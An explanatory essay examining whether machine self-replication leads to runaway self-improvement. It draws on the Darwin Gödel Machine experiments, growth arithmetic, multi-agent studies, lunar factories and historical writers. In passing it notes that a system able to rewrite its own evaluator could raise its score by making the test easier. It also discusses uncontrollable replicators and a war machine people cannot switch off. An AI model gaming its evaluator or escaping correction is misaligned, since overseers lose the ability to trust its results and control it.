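4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems, beginning with ten and adding more if it does well.
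5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent does not have to score higher than its parent to enter the archive. A lower score only makes it less likely to be chosen as a parent, so the system can explore changes that help later. In one experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, or standard sets of problems. SWE-bench consists of tasks that require changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers then ran the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark not used to develop them.

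| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, all problems | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after a switch to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after a switch to the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

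The best agents had gained the ability to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file and to replace a particular piece of text. They also made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose the best solution. Luck affects every score, so choosing the top scorer from many agents slightly exaggerates its ability. But the gains on the other benchmark show that the agents had not just adapted to one set of problems, although the agent from Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

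Two comparisons help explain where the gains came from. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is the best evidence that the full system had some recursive self-improvement, since its later progress depended on agents that had become better at making changes. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made further progress harder.

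People still controlled much of the process. The language models inside the agents never changed, and the agents could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers also chose the benchmarks and assumed that agents that scored higher on them would be better at improving themselves. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

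Each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine starts from its parent's code, which closely resembles reproduction. If step 3 produced exact copies, though, every agent in the archive would be the same as the first, and none would be better at coding after 80 rounds. The comparison in which the original agent made every change also produced a series of new agents, but its progress levelled off.

Newer systems can change more of their own improvement process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only within limited periods so that the standard does not shift too fast. A system that could freely rewrite its evaluator could raise its score by making the test easier.

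### When gains compound

Even if each improvement helps with the next, the total may not grow very large. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points on some open-ended scale, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds the total gain is

10 × (1 − r<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − r),

or simply 10n if r is exactly 1. If r is less than 1, the total can never exceed 10 / (1 − r), however many rounds there are.

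| r | Gain in the second round | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | just under 20 | just under 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.2 | 12 | about 260 | about 1,870 | none |

With r at 0.9, the system keeps improving forever, but its total gain never exceeds 100 points. In the first few rounds, this looks much like steady growth. After three rounds the system has gained 27 points, compared with 30 under steady growth, and an ordinary test could easily miss the difference.

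The value of r depends on how much better the system gets at finding improvements and how much harder the remaining improvements are to find. Suppose each round makes the system 30 per cent more productive as a designer. If the next improvement is 60 per cent harder to find, r is 1.3 / 1.6, or about 0.8, and progress fades. If it is only 8 per cent harder, the same gain in productivity makes r about 1.2, and progress accelerates. Good showed why an ultraintelligent machine would be a productive designer, but not how quickly the problems would get harder.

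Progress can also speed up for a while if rounds get shorter, even when r is no greater than 1. If every round adds 10 points, the first takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, then all the later rounds, however many there are, fit into the second year. In theory, the gain in that year has no limit. In practice, this could not continue for long, because experiments and factories need a minimum amount of time.

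Copying a machine exactly does not improve its ability, so the first gain is zero instead of 10. Multiplying zero by 1.2 any number of times still gives zero.

### How far AI systems improve their successors in 2026

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, but they disagree about whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement. According to a September 2026 report in Mint, some use the term for any help AI gives in improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job without people.

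Mint reports that, by a measure Anthropic published, its model Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's model research and development. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic's figure for February 2026 was under 1 per cent, so the share rose very quickly. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they are less independent than we would like.

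If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, and people took as long as before to do the other 74 per cent, the whole would take 74 per cent of the original time. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation is crude, because Claude may also help with tasks that people lead, and some tasks delay a project more than others. But it shows why people can remain a bottleneck even when machines do a lot of the work.

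OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct its work. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Experts interviewed by Mint interpret this progress differently. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that researchers had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. In his view, attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, because it works much faster than people. Thickstun is talking mainly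 about the size of the gains so far, and Aguirre about the direction of the trend, so both could be right. We can't infer the value of r from either the share of work that Claude leads or the existence of a research intern.

Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each new Grok model, made by his company xAI, "is built by the one before it", though he added that the process was not yet fully automatic. His description would also fit a line of self-reproducing machines, but a company trains a new model to get one that differs from the old one and performs better. If it only wanted a copy of its current model, it could duplicate a file in minutes.

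Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on black holes, doubts that such efforts will lead to runaway improvement. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that AI systems can improve parts of the machinery by which they learn. One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, which has proposed and tested changes to algorithms used in training its own language model. But he argues that none of this comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

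Klainerman compares achieving runaway self-improvement in AI with making self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, which he regards as a more modest goal. Scientists have attempted it for about 70 years. They have made many of the components but have not got them to sustain one another, and a reaction that works alone may fail when another compound is present. His comparison is about autonomy, since a living system continues without scientists redesigning it, and an AI system would have to keep improving with only computing resources, power and data.

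The comparison gives us reason to expect trouble when people withdraw from a process that has depended on them, but it is a weaker guide to how hard the task is. Chemists who start from simple molecules have no working cell to modify, whereas an AI company has a research process that already works with people in it. The company can hand over one step at a time and check whether the rest still runs.

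Klainerman also sees a problem with the evaluator. Current systems pursue objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. He asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics, since these discoveries changed the framework scientists had been working in. He has similar doubts about the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, because he thinks proving theorems is different from inventing the concepts behind new theories.

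However, an evaluator does not have to describe a discovery in advance. Nobody before Einstein could have written a test that specified general relativity, but astronomers could check its predictions once he had proposed it. A machine might propose new ideas and use experiments to decide which to keep. It is harder to say whether it could find good ideas often enough, and Klainerman expects people to keep producing the major ones for the foreseeable future. If he is right, r will fall below 1 whenever the gains from existing methods start to run out, and it will stay there until a person thinks of something new.

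## When a larger number of copies can do more than one

After ten doublings, each of the 1,024 machines in the earlier example still scored 62. But a group can often do things that none of its members can do alone. Suppose a program takes a day to translate a book, and a library wants 1,000 books translated by the end of the week. One copy of the program would finish more than two and a half years late. A thousand copies on a thousand computers would finish in a day. The library can now meet a deadline it couldn't meet before, even though no copy has become a better translator. This is the strongest reply to the claim that replication adds no capability.

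A thousand copies of a system that translates one book a day can translate a thousand books a day if each has its own computer. Exact copying can therefore raise what the group can do without changing what each copy can do, so it is better to measure the two separately. If we measured only what a system can do with a given amount of time and resources, we would miss the group's gain. That gain matters because a replicating machine may build or gather the resources its copies use.

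In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "collective superintelligence" as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. He noted that a group can become more intelligent by gaining members, gaining better members or organising itself better. Exact copying only adds members. Bostrom expected groups to do best on problems that divide into parts that members can solve and check separately. Copies of a translation program could divide a library between them, for example, but if the original program translates poetry badly, so will every copy.

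### A hundred attempts at one task

Some tasks need only one success. Suppose that a program has a 1 per cent chance of proving a certain theorem, and that another program can check whether a proof is valid. If n copies make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>.

With 100 copies this is about 63 per cent. The result depends on the attempts being different and on something recognising the valid proof.

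| What the copies do | 1 copy | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make independent attempts, with a reliable check | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Make independent attempts, with no check, so that someone picks an answer at random | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Make identical attempts | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Attempt something none of them has any chance of doing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, the program always gives the same output for the same theorem, so "1 per cent" means it can prove one theorem in a hundred and will fail every time on the rest.

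Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies can give different answers to one question. Their mistakes may still be similar, because they share weights. A model that proves 1 per cent of a set of theorems might have a 1 per cent chance at each, or it might always prove the same few and never the rest. A hundred attempts at each theorem would raise its score to 63 per cent in the first case and leave it at 1 per cent in the second. The average score on single attempts is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict how much copying will help.

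Voting can sometimes replace a checker. If each of 101 copies has an independent 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If that chance falls to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time, because voting strengthens whatever tendency the copies already have.

A single machine could also make a hundred different attempts in turn and reach the same 63 per cent. The copies save time, which matters when there is a deadline, and they allow further attempts when a failure destroys the machine that made it.

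### Dividing one job

Other tasks have many parts, and all of them need doing. In 1967 the American computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits the benefit of extra processors. If copies can share a fraction p of the job equally, at no cost, then n copies finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

| Copies | Speed-up if 90% of the job divides | Speed-up if 99% divides |
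|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| No limit | 10 times | 100 times |

If 90 per cent of a job can be divided among copies, ten copies finish it about five times as fast as one. Adding another 990 does not quite double that speed. Faster copies would help more at that point, because they would also shorten the part that one copy has to do alone.

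Because of these limits, we cannot work out how much an AI company gains from running many agents just from the number it reports. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one research platform. If 99 per cent of a single project could be divided among them, they would work slightly less than 100 times as fast as one agent. On 30,000 unrelated projects, they could do 30,000 times as much work as one agent. The real gain lies somewhere between these extremes.

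### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Amdahl's formula assumes that cooperation adds no overhead, but AI agents need time and computing power to read each other's messages. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the net effect of using several agents by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system pooled their results. In decentralised teams they exchanged messages, and in centralised teams a coordinator assigned and checked the work. Hybrid teams had a coordinator, but their agents could also message each other.

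Each team had the same computing budget as the single agent, so any advantage came from how the team organised its work.

| Task | Kind of team | Change in score compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

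The financial analysis result is good evidence for the reply, because a team did much better than one agent with no more computing power. But the planning result shows that splitting the same budget among several agents can also greatly reduce performance. Independent teams, the closest to a simple collection of copies, did worst at planning. By the researchers' measure, they amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked results.

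Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of a task. If this holds generally, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve, though they may become useful on harder tasks. The exact threshold is uncertain because their statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best kind of team in 87 per cent of new cases.

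Real copies may run on their own computers, so it also matters what happens when the amount of computing grows with the team. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, let teams use more computing as they grew from one agent to eight. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, with different instructions about their personality, beliefs and expertise. They took turns speaking for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent wrote the final answer.

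Teams that ran on small models did not reliably beat a single agent. With larger models, performance often rose to a peak and then fell as agents were added. On logical reasoning, one large model's score dropped by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. The researchers wondered whether the agents were losing track of a long conversation, so they padded the shorter conversations with meaningless text until all were the same length. In abstract algebra, the score still rose from 61 per cent with two agents to 73 per cent with four, and then fell to 65 per cent with eight. The researchers used only 17 questions per subject and ran each three times, so the fall from 73 to 65 per cent amounts to four answers out of 51. The models were also fairly old by 2026.

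The extra reading that comes with adding agents is easier to establish. If all the messages are equally long, a single agent in this design reads the equivalent of 6 messages over the three rounds and the final answer. Eight agents together read the equivalent of 300, or 50 times as much.

Better organisation can reduce this problem. Li and colleagues mention MacNet, a system in which agents pass information only to certain others. Its performance kept rising as it grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, but along an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens.

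Some of a team's ability may also come from the instructions its members follow. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance while processing much less text. The single agent starts to choose the wrong skills when the library contains many that are easy to confuse, so dividing them among several agents might then be worthwhile.

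### A factory on the Moon

Physical machines give the clearest example of a group that achieves far more than any of its members. Freitas and Merkle describe a NASA working group that considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A plant that started from a 100-ton payload and did not replicate would need 6,000 years, which implies about 167 tons a year. If the plant and its copies instead doubled in number ten times before making solar cells, the resulting 1,024 plants would finish the job in less than six years, though each would still make only about 167 tons a year.

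In 1980 a team at a NASA summer study designed a lunar factory that could build more factories. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), which presents the design, distinguishes three kinds of change that people often confuse. In replication, the factory makes a complete copy of itself. In growth, it adds mass but keeps its original design. In evolution, its structure or function becomes more complex.

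According to the *Feasibility* section, the factory would start as a 100-ton "seed" and make 100 tons of its own components each working year, which takes two calendar years in the team's timetable. The team calculated how fast the factories would multiply if each built its own copy, and if all of them worked together on one new factory at a time.

| Working years | Factories, if each builds its own copy | Tons a year | Factories, if all build each copy together | Tons a year |
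|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1,236,700 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 1,638,400 | 1,835,426 | 183,542,600 |

Every factory in the table makes 100 tons a year, so all the growth in output comes from growth in number. Cooperation speeds up that growth because each new factory is ready sooner and can then help build the next. After ten working years, there are 24 times as many factories with cooperation as without it, although every factory has the same design.

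The faster schedule assumes that the work of building a factory can be divided perfectly among the existing factories. By the tenth year, more than 12,000 factories working together would have to build a new 100-ton factory in under an hour. Some steps must follow others, so real growth would probably fall between the two schedules. The team's claim that output could reach a million tons a year in ten years is therefore very optimistic. Those are also working years, which would take 20 calendar years.

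Supplies from outside are another limit. The team thought it might be cheaper to import 5 to 10 per cent of each factory's material from Earth, as "vitamins" that are hard to make on the Moon, than to make everything there. At 5 per cent, doubling from 512 factories to 1,024 would take 2,560 tons of imports, more than 25 times the mass of the original seed. Space would eventually run out too, because about three billion seeds would cover the whole Moon.

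The team expected later factories to be better than the first. *Replicating Systems Concepts* says engineers could improve, reorganise or enlarge them "by remote design and control". The better designs would come from Earth, and replication would spread them. *Theoretical Background*, the section on von Neumann, calls self-replication potentially "explosive", but it uses the word for growth in numbers, whereas von Neumann used it for growth in complexity.

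### The industrial explosion

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought described a similar process on Earth, which they called an industrial explosion. Once AI and robots can do people's work, machines could build more machines without waiting for more workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, it would produce about a thousand times as much after ten years.

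The number of robots is already growing quickly, but people build them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, they would make about 16 million a year five years later. Epoch AI expects robots to speed up robot production only after a large number are in use, so the present growth is not evidence of self-replication.

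Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide the industrial explosion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines replicate, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. Replication explains the growth within the second phase, but the third requires new technology. They also discuss whether the economy could eventually double every week. If a robot factory takes a year to build another, a million such factories will still take a year to double in number. To double every week, they would need a faster design or a much better way of working together.

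Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. This is plausible if we measure improvement by total output, because a factory that can build another factory can double output without new ideas. But building another factory doesn't improve what each one can do.

Growth can lead to better designs when people learn from it. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. After ten doublings at that rate, an aeroplane would need about 11 per cent of the original labour. But factories that repeat exactly the same steps gain no such benefit, however many aeroplanes they make.

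### When copies search for better designs

Copies contribute most to improvement when they test different designs. Suppose a machine's current design scores 62. Most changes do harm, so modified designs average 52, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Each copy tests one modified design.

| Modified designs tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59.7 |
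| 100 | 64.5 |
| 1,000 | 68.2 |
| 10,000 | 71.3 |

Ten copies will usually find nothing better than their present design, while a thousand will probably find a clear improvement. If all thousand tested the present design instead, each would get 62. A single machine could test the modified designs one by one, but it would take a thousand times as long.

However, each tenfold increase in copies brings a smaller gain than the last, and searching in several rounds is often better. Suppose 100 copies complete ten rounds, each round starts from the best design so far, and the modified designs always average ten points below that design. The copies test 1,000 designs in all and reach a score of about 88, compared with 68 for 1,000 copies in a single round. Adding copies lets each round test more designs, but a round still cannot start until the previous one has produced a result.

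In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a typical person at most mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms even large groups of human experts. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than today's AI, would together amount to ASI. That argument relies on speed as well as number, and speed also helps with work that can't be divided among copies.

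Human organisations benefit from doing many things at once and from having members with different skills. Copies can also do many things at once, but Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group gains if all its members run on the same model.

Genewein and colleagues also describe "cooperative" recursive self-improvement, in which specialisation saves resources, the group uses the savings to grow, and a larger group can specialise further. They point out that Albert Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food. Growth in number is part of this loop, but the savings come from members becoming different from one another. In today's AI teams, the specialists are often copies of a general model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues think much of the gain comes from working in parallel. They leave open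 whether specialisation will matter more in future.

AI copies can also share what they learn more directly than people can. If a thousand copies of a model each practise something different, a training program can average the changes to their weights and give the result to all of them. The training program still needs a measure of which changes are good.

More copies could also help when improvements become harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, whereas a company with enough computers could start 18 times as many automated researchers within hours. The new researchers don't need to be smarter than the old ones to keep progress going, as long as they divide the work and don't all try the same ideas.

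More copies would still need to find out which ideas work. Suppose a laboratory has one machine for testing new chips, and each test takes a day. Ten automated researchers who each propose a chip every ten days will keep the machine busy. If the laboratory starts another 170, it will have 18 proposals a day and still test only one. The extra researchers can help choose which chip to test, but they cannot increase the number of tests unless they improve the machine or build another.

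## The argument from self-reproduction to runaway improvement, premise by premise

When a laboratory starts another 170 automated researchers, it decides how many to run and what they work on. Since the nineteenth century, people have imagined machines that multiply without anyone deciding that they should, and that improve as they multiply. Few writers set out the whole argument, which has six steps.

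1. A machine can make another machine like itself.
2. So such machines can multiply without human help.
3. The copies differ from one another, and their own copies inherit the differences.
4. The variants that spread better take over.
5. The variants that spread better are more capable, or more intelligent.
6. Each gain in capability makes the next one come sooner.

If all six are true, machines that reproduce will get better at an increasing rate.

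| Step | How well established | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can make its like | Proved in theory, and done with software and simple physical models | The surroundings supply suitable parts |
| Such machines multiply without human help | True of some software while people keep the computers running; nobody has built a physical machine that does it from raw materials | There is enough energy and material, and each machine leaves more than one surviving offspring on average |
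| The copies vary heritably | Possible, but often easy to prevent | Something changes the part of the machine that offspring inherit |
| Better spreaders take over | Follows mathematically once variants differ in how fast they spread | The difference lasts long enough |
| Better spreaders are more capable | False as a general rule | Ability brings in more copies than it costs |
| Each gain speeds the next | Unproved | The machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find |

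The fifth step is the easiest to leave out, because a variant that is better at spreading sounds like a better machine.

Every uncertain step lowers the probability of the conclusion. Suppose we accept the first and fourth steps and think each of the others 80 per cent likely, given the steps before it. The probability that all the steps hold is then about 41 per cent. Runaway improvement could still happen in another way, for example if machines became better than people at designing machines, as Good expected.

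### Machines that multiply

Even pieces of wood can reproduce. In the late 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose made blocks of two shapes, A and B, that could hook together in either order. *From Idea to Reality* reports that when he shook loose blocks in a narrow channel, they never joined up by themselves. If he first put in a linked pair, A-B, the loose blocks that bumped into it turned the right way and formed more A-B pairs. A B-A pair produced only B-A pairs. In 1958 Penrose's film of his models was part of a genetics congress in Montreal, and the Montreal Gazette's report raised the prospect of a self-replicator that got "out of control". The wooden blocks could keep reproducing only if someone supplied more of them and shook the channel.

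A machine that can reproduce may still be unable to multiply without help. Von Neumann put off the question of energy, and he gave his machine no means of repairing itself. In 1956 Edward Moore, who later proposed the formal standard for self-replication, described an "artificial living plant" that would have to operate in the real world, taking materials from air, water and soil, and energy from sunlight. He thought a research project might produce one in five to ten years for 50 to 70 million dollars if all went well, but nobody has built one.

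Moore expected the machines to be small or very thin. A machine that is twice as long, wide and high has eight times the mass and so needs about eight times the energy, but it catches only four times the sunlight. His economic condition was that the machines should double in number faster than money doubles at compound interest.

A population grows only if each machine leaves, on average, more than one offspring that goes on to reproduce. If each machine leaves an average of 1.2 such offspring and then wears out, a population of a thousand will grow to about 38,000 after 20 generations. If damage and shortages reduce the average to 0.8, it will shrink to about 12.

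Moore accepted that his machines would multiply but advised against letting a machine evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". A designer can therefore build machines that satisfy the first two steps of the argument but not the third.

### From spreading to intelligence

Barricelli's earliest experiments, which he worked out by hand on graph paper, had heritable variation and competition but no growth in ability. He wrote whole numbers in a row of squares. At each step a number copied itself that many squares along, so a 3 put another 3 three squares to the right, and a −3 copied itself three squares to the left. If two numbers were due to land in the same square, he wrote a different number there, which served as a mutation. The population adapted to its conditions and could reach a stable state. But Barricelli saw that no matter how many mutations occurred, the numbers would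 "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

His first set of rules allowed reproduction, variation and competition, but nothing more capable could evolve under it. He got further by changing the rules so that each number could reproduce only with the support of another number in a particular place nearby. Groups of numbers then had to reproduce together, so mutation and selection could act on larger structures.

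The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask suggested in 1961 how evolving machines might keep advancing without a designer building in a reward for progress. If other evolving machines make up more and more of each machine's surroundings, an advance in one creates new difficulties for the rest. This is one of the better arguments for expecting selection to favour ability, since greater cleverness may help a machine deal with clever rivals. But a machine may also deal with them by copying itself faster or living off their code, as Tierra's parasites did.

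Machines that copy themselves faster may also improve faster later on, because they have more descendants and so useful mutations should turn up more often. But a useful mutation usually has to spread before later ones can build on it, and this takes more generations in a larger population. The mining machine without a drill, with its 10 per cent advantage, needed about 145 generations to go from one machine in a million to half the population. Starting from one in a billion, it would need about 217.

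Gains could speed up more if machines changed their own designs deliberately. *More Recent Developments* discusses a 1991 paper by J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta d'A. Belin, who thought that artificial organisms might modify their own genetic material and so evolve faster. An organism that got better at this could use its new skill in the next round of changes. That would be recursive self-improvement, but it would come from the organism's skill at design, which a single long-lived machine could also have.

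Reproducing machines can also depend on designers elsewhere for new designs. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a self-reproducing space probe could never become obsolete, because its makers could send it instructions by radio to build the latest devices. If the makers stopped sending new plans, the probe could keep multiplying but would make the same devices as before.

### Butler's machines and Marshall's

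An author can discuss self-replication and self-improvement together without confusing them. The mistake is to treat copying as the reason for improvement when nothing connects the two. We can often check for this mistake by removing every sentence about copying. If the case for improvement is just as strong without those sentences, the author mentioned the two ideas together but didn't use one to support the other.

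By this test Samuel Butler did not make the mistake in 1863, although people often cite him as an early prophet of self-reproducing machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he compared the lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, and concluded that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants. He wrote that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

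Butler explained this progress by human choice. Among machines, he wrote, "subservience to the use of man" plays the role that natural selection plays among living things. One of his examples is the watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Watches became smaller without reproducing, because people wanted small ones and made more of them.

He also wrote that the birth of new machines "will remain always in our hands", but later in the letter he allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since nothing would please people more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". His forecast of machine supremacy did not depend on machines reproducing, because he expected people to keep improving them and to grow more dependent on them. The weak point is his assumption that machines would keep improving until they surpassed us, which he supported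 only with their past progress.

*Babbage Meets Darwin*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, traces how Butler developed the idea. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), machines reproduce collectively, with some kinds making others, much as ants in a colony specialise. People work hard at "making machines breed better and better", and there "seem no limits" to what accumulated improvements could achieve. Butler still relied on people to do the breeding and had no argument that improvement would be unlimited.

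The American botanist Asa Gray had made the role of people even clearer in an 1860 review of Darwin. He described how boat-builders alter a boat, keep the best forms for each use and abandon the others. "If boats could engender", he wrote, they would pass on such variations as cattle do. Boats cannot reproduce, but the scow, the skiff and the sloop had developed anyway because builders copied good designs.

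Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, came much closer to the full argument in about 1867. In a paper for a Cambridge discussion club, he imagined a machine that learned. It contained many wheels, and whenever two turned together, the machine joined them with a light band. Each repetition tightened the band, until turning one wheel would reliably turn the other. He then supposed the machine could make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. The machines "most suited to the environment" would get fuel most easily and stay active longest, so natural selection would operate.

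Marshall thus supplied heritable variation and a reason for some variants to do better. But he assumed that the machine could build another. His machine also learned before it reproduced, so its intelligence did not originate in reproduction. He thought selection might later help machines develop cooperation, sympathy and moral character. That depends on whether sympathetic machines would get more fuel than selfish ones, which selection alone does not determine.

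### Wiener on learning and reproduction

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1961 he added a chapter on learning and self-reproducing machines to his 1948 book *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1961). He wrote that learning and self-reproduction, "different as they appear, are intimately related". An animal that learns adjusts to its surroundings within its own lifetime, while a species adjusts over generations if its members vary, offspring inherit the variation, and some variants survive better. Wiener called the species' adjustment a kind of learning by the race.

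The connection he drew between reproduction and learning therefore depends on heritable variation and selection, and he stated both conditions. He also saw that selection can have very different results. He thought much of human evolution had gone into making people good at learning. He believed birds had evolved elaborate behaviour that they perform correctly the first time, and had little capacity for learning, perhaps because flight demands so much of the nervous system. Later research on crows and parrots suggests he underrated birds. Even so, his comparison allows for a species that adapts successfully without its members becoming more intelligent.

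Wiener also designed a way for a machine to pass on its behaviour. He considered devices that turn one varying electrical signal into another, and showed that a sum of standard circuits can imitate such a device as closely as we like. Let y be the output of the device and w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and so on the outputs of the standard circuits, when all of them receive the same random electrical noise. Then, approximately,

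y = a<sub>1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub>w<sub>3</sub> + …

To make the copy, we need the numbers a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on. Wiener chose the circuits so that the product of any two different outputs averages zero over time, while the square of each output averages one. If we multiply y by w<sub>1</sub> and take the average, every term except the first disappears and the result is a<sub>1</sub>. The apparatus can find every number this way and use it to set a dial. Once it has set all the dials, the standard circuits together behave like the original device, without anyone needing to look inside the original.

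The measurements are never perfect. If the true value of a<sub>1</sub> is 3 and the apparatus measures 2.9, the copy will behave slightly differently from the original. A copy of that copy will start from 2.9. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) points out that these machines therefore have both variation and inheritance.

As Wiener wrote in the same book, natural selection also needs some variants to do better than others, but he did not describe how a dial setting could make a device more likely to be copied. *From Idea to Reality* criticises the design because the copied behaviour plays no active part in the copying. For the same reason, a device set to 2.9 has no advantage over one set to 3 unless the operator prefers it. Wiener did not claim otherwise. He showed only that machines could have the raw material for evolution.

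His warnings in *Cybernetics* were about learning machines. He feared that a government might train a machine on war games and then let it direct a nuclear war, where it would pursue victory exactly as its programmers had defined it. People might not recognise the danger in time to turn it off. He compared such machines to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which floods the house with water because the apprentice cannot cancel his instruction to fetch it. The apprentice breaks the broom in two and each half goes on fetching water, but the flooding began when there was only one broom.

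Other scientists of the period were less thorough. Konrad Zuse ended a 1957 lecture by suggesting that a self-reproducing workshop could also make computing devices, and that this might be a way to evolve an artificial intelligence better than people at invention. He did not say what would make the devices evolve in that direction, and he asked his audience to forgive him for letting his imagination run. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov was more careful in 1961. He asked whether machines could reproduce, and whether progressive evolution could then lead to machines "of a higher degree of perfection than the originals". He argued only that there was no fundamental reason why this could not happen.

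### Drexler and Joy on replicators out of control

K. Eric Drexler made runaway replication widely known in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a microscopic machine floating in a bottle of chemicals that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. If every copy does the same, the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours, to over 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals did not run out long before.

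The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to identical machines. Drexler used the term "grey goo" for the danger that tough replicators might consume the living world simply by spreading faster than living things. He wrote that such replicators might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass", and that they might be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable.

*Engines of Creation* also discusses artificial intelligence, including machines that would design other machines much faster than human engineers. Drexler treated replicators and thinking machines as two threats, and he based his case for rapid progress in design on the speed of the thinking machines. The book has helped readers associate the two ideas, but Drexler did not derive intelligence from replication.

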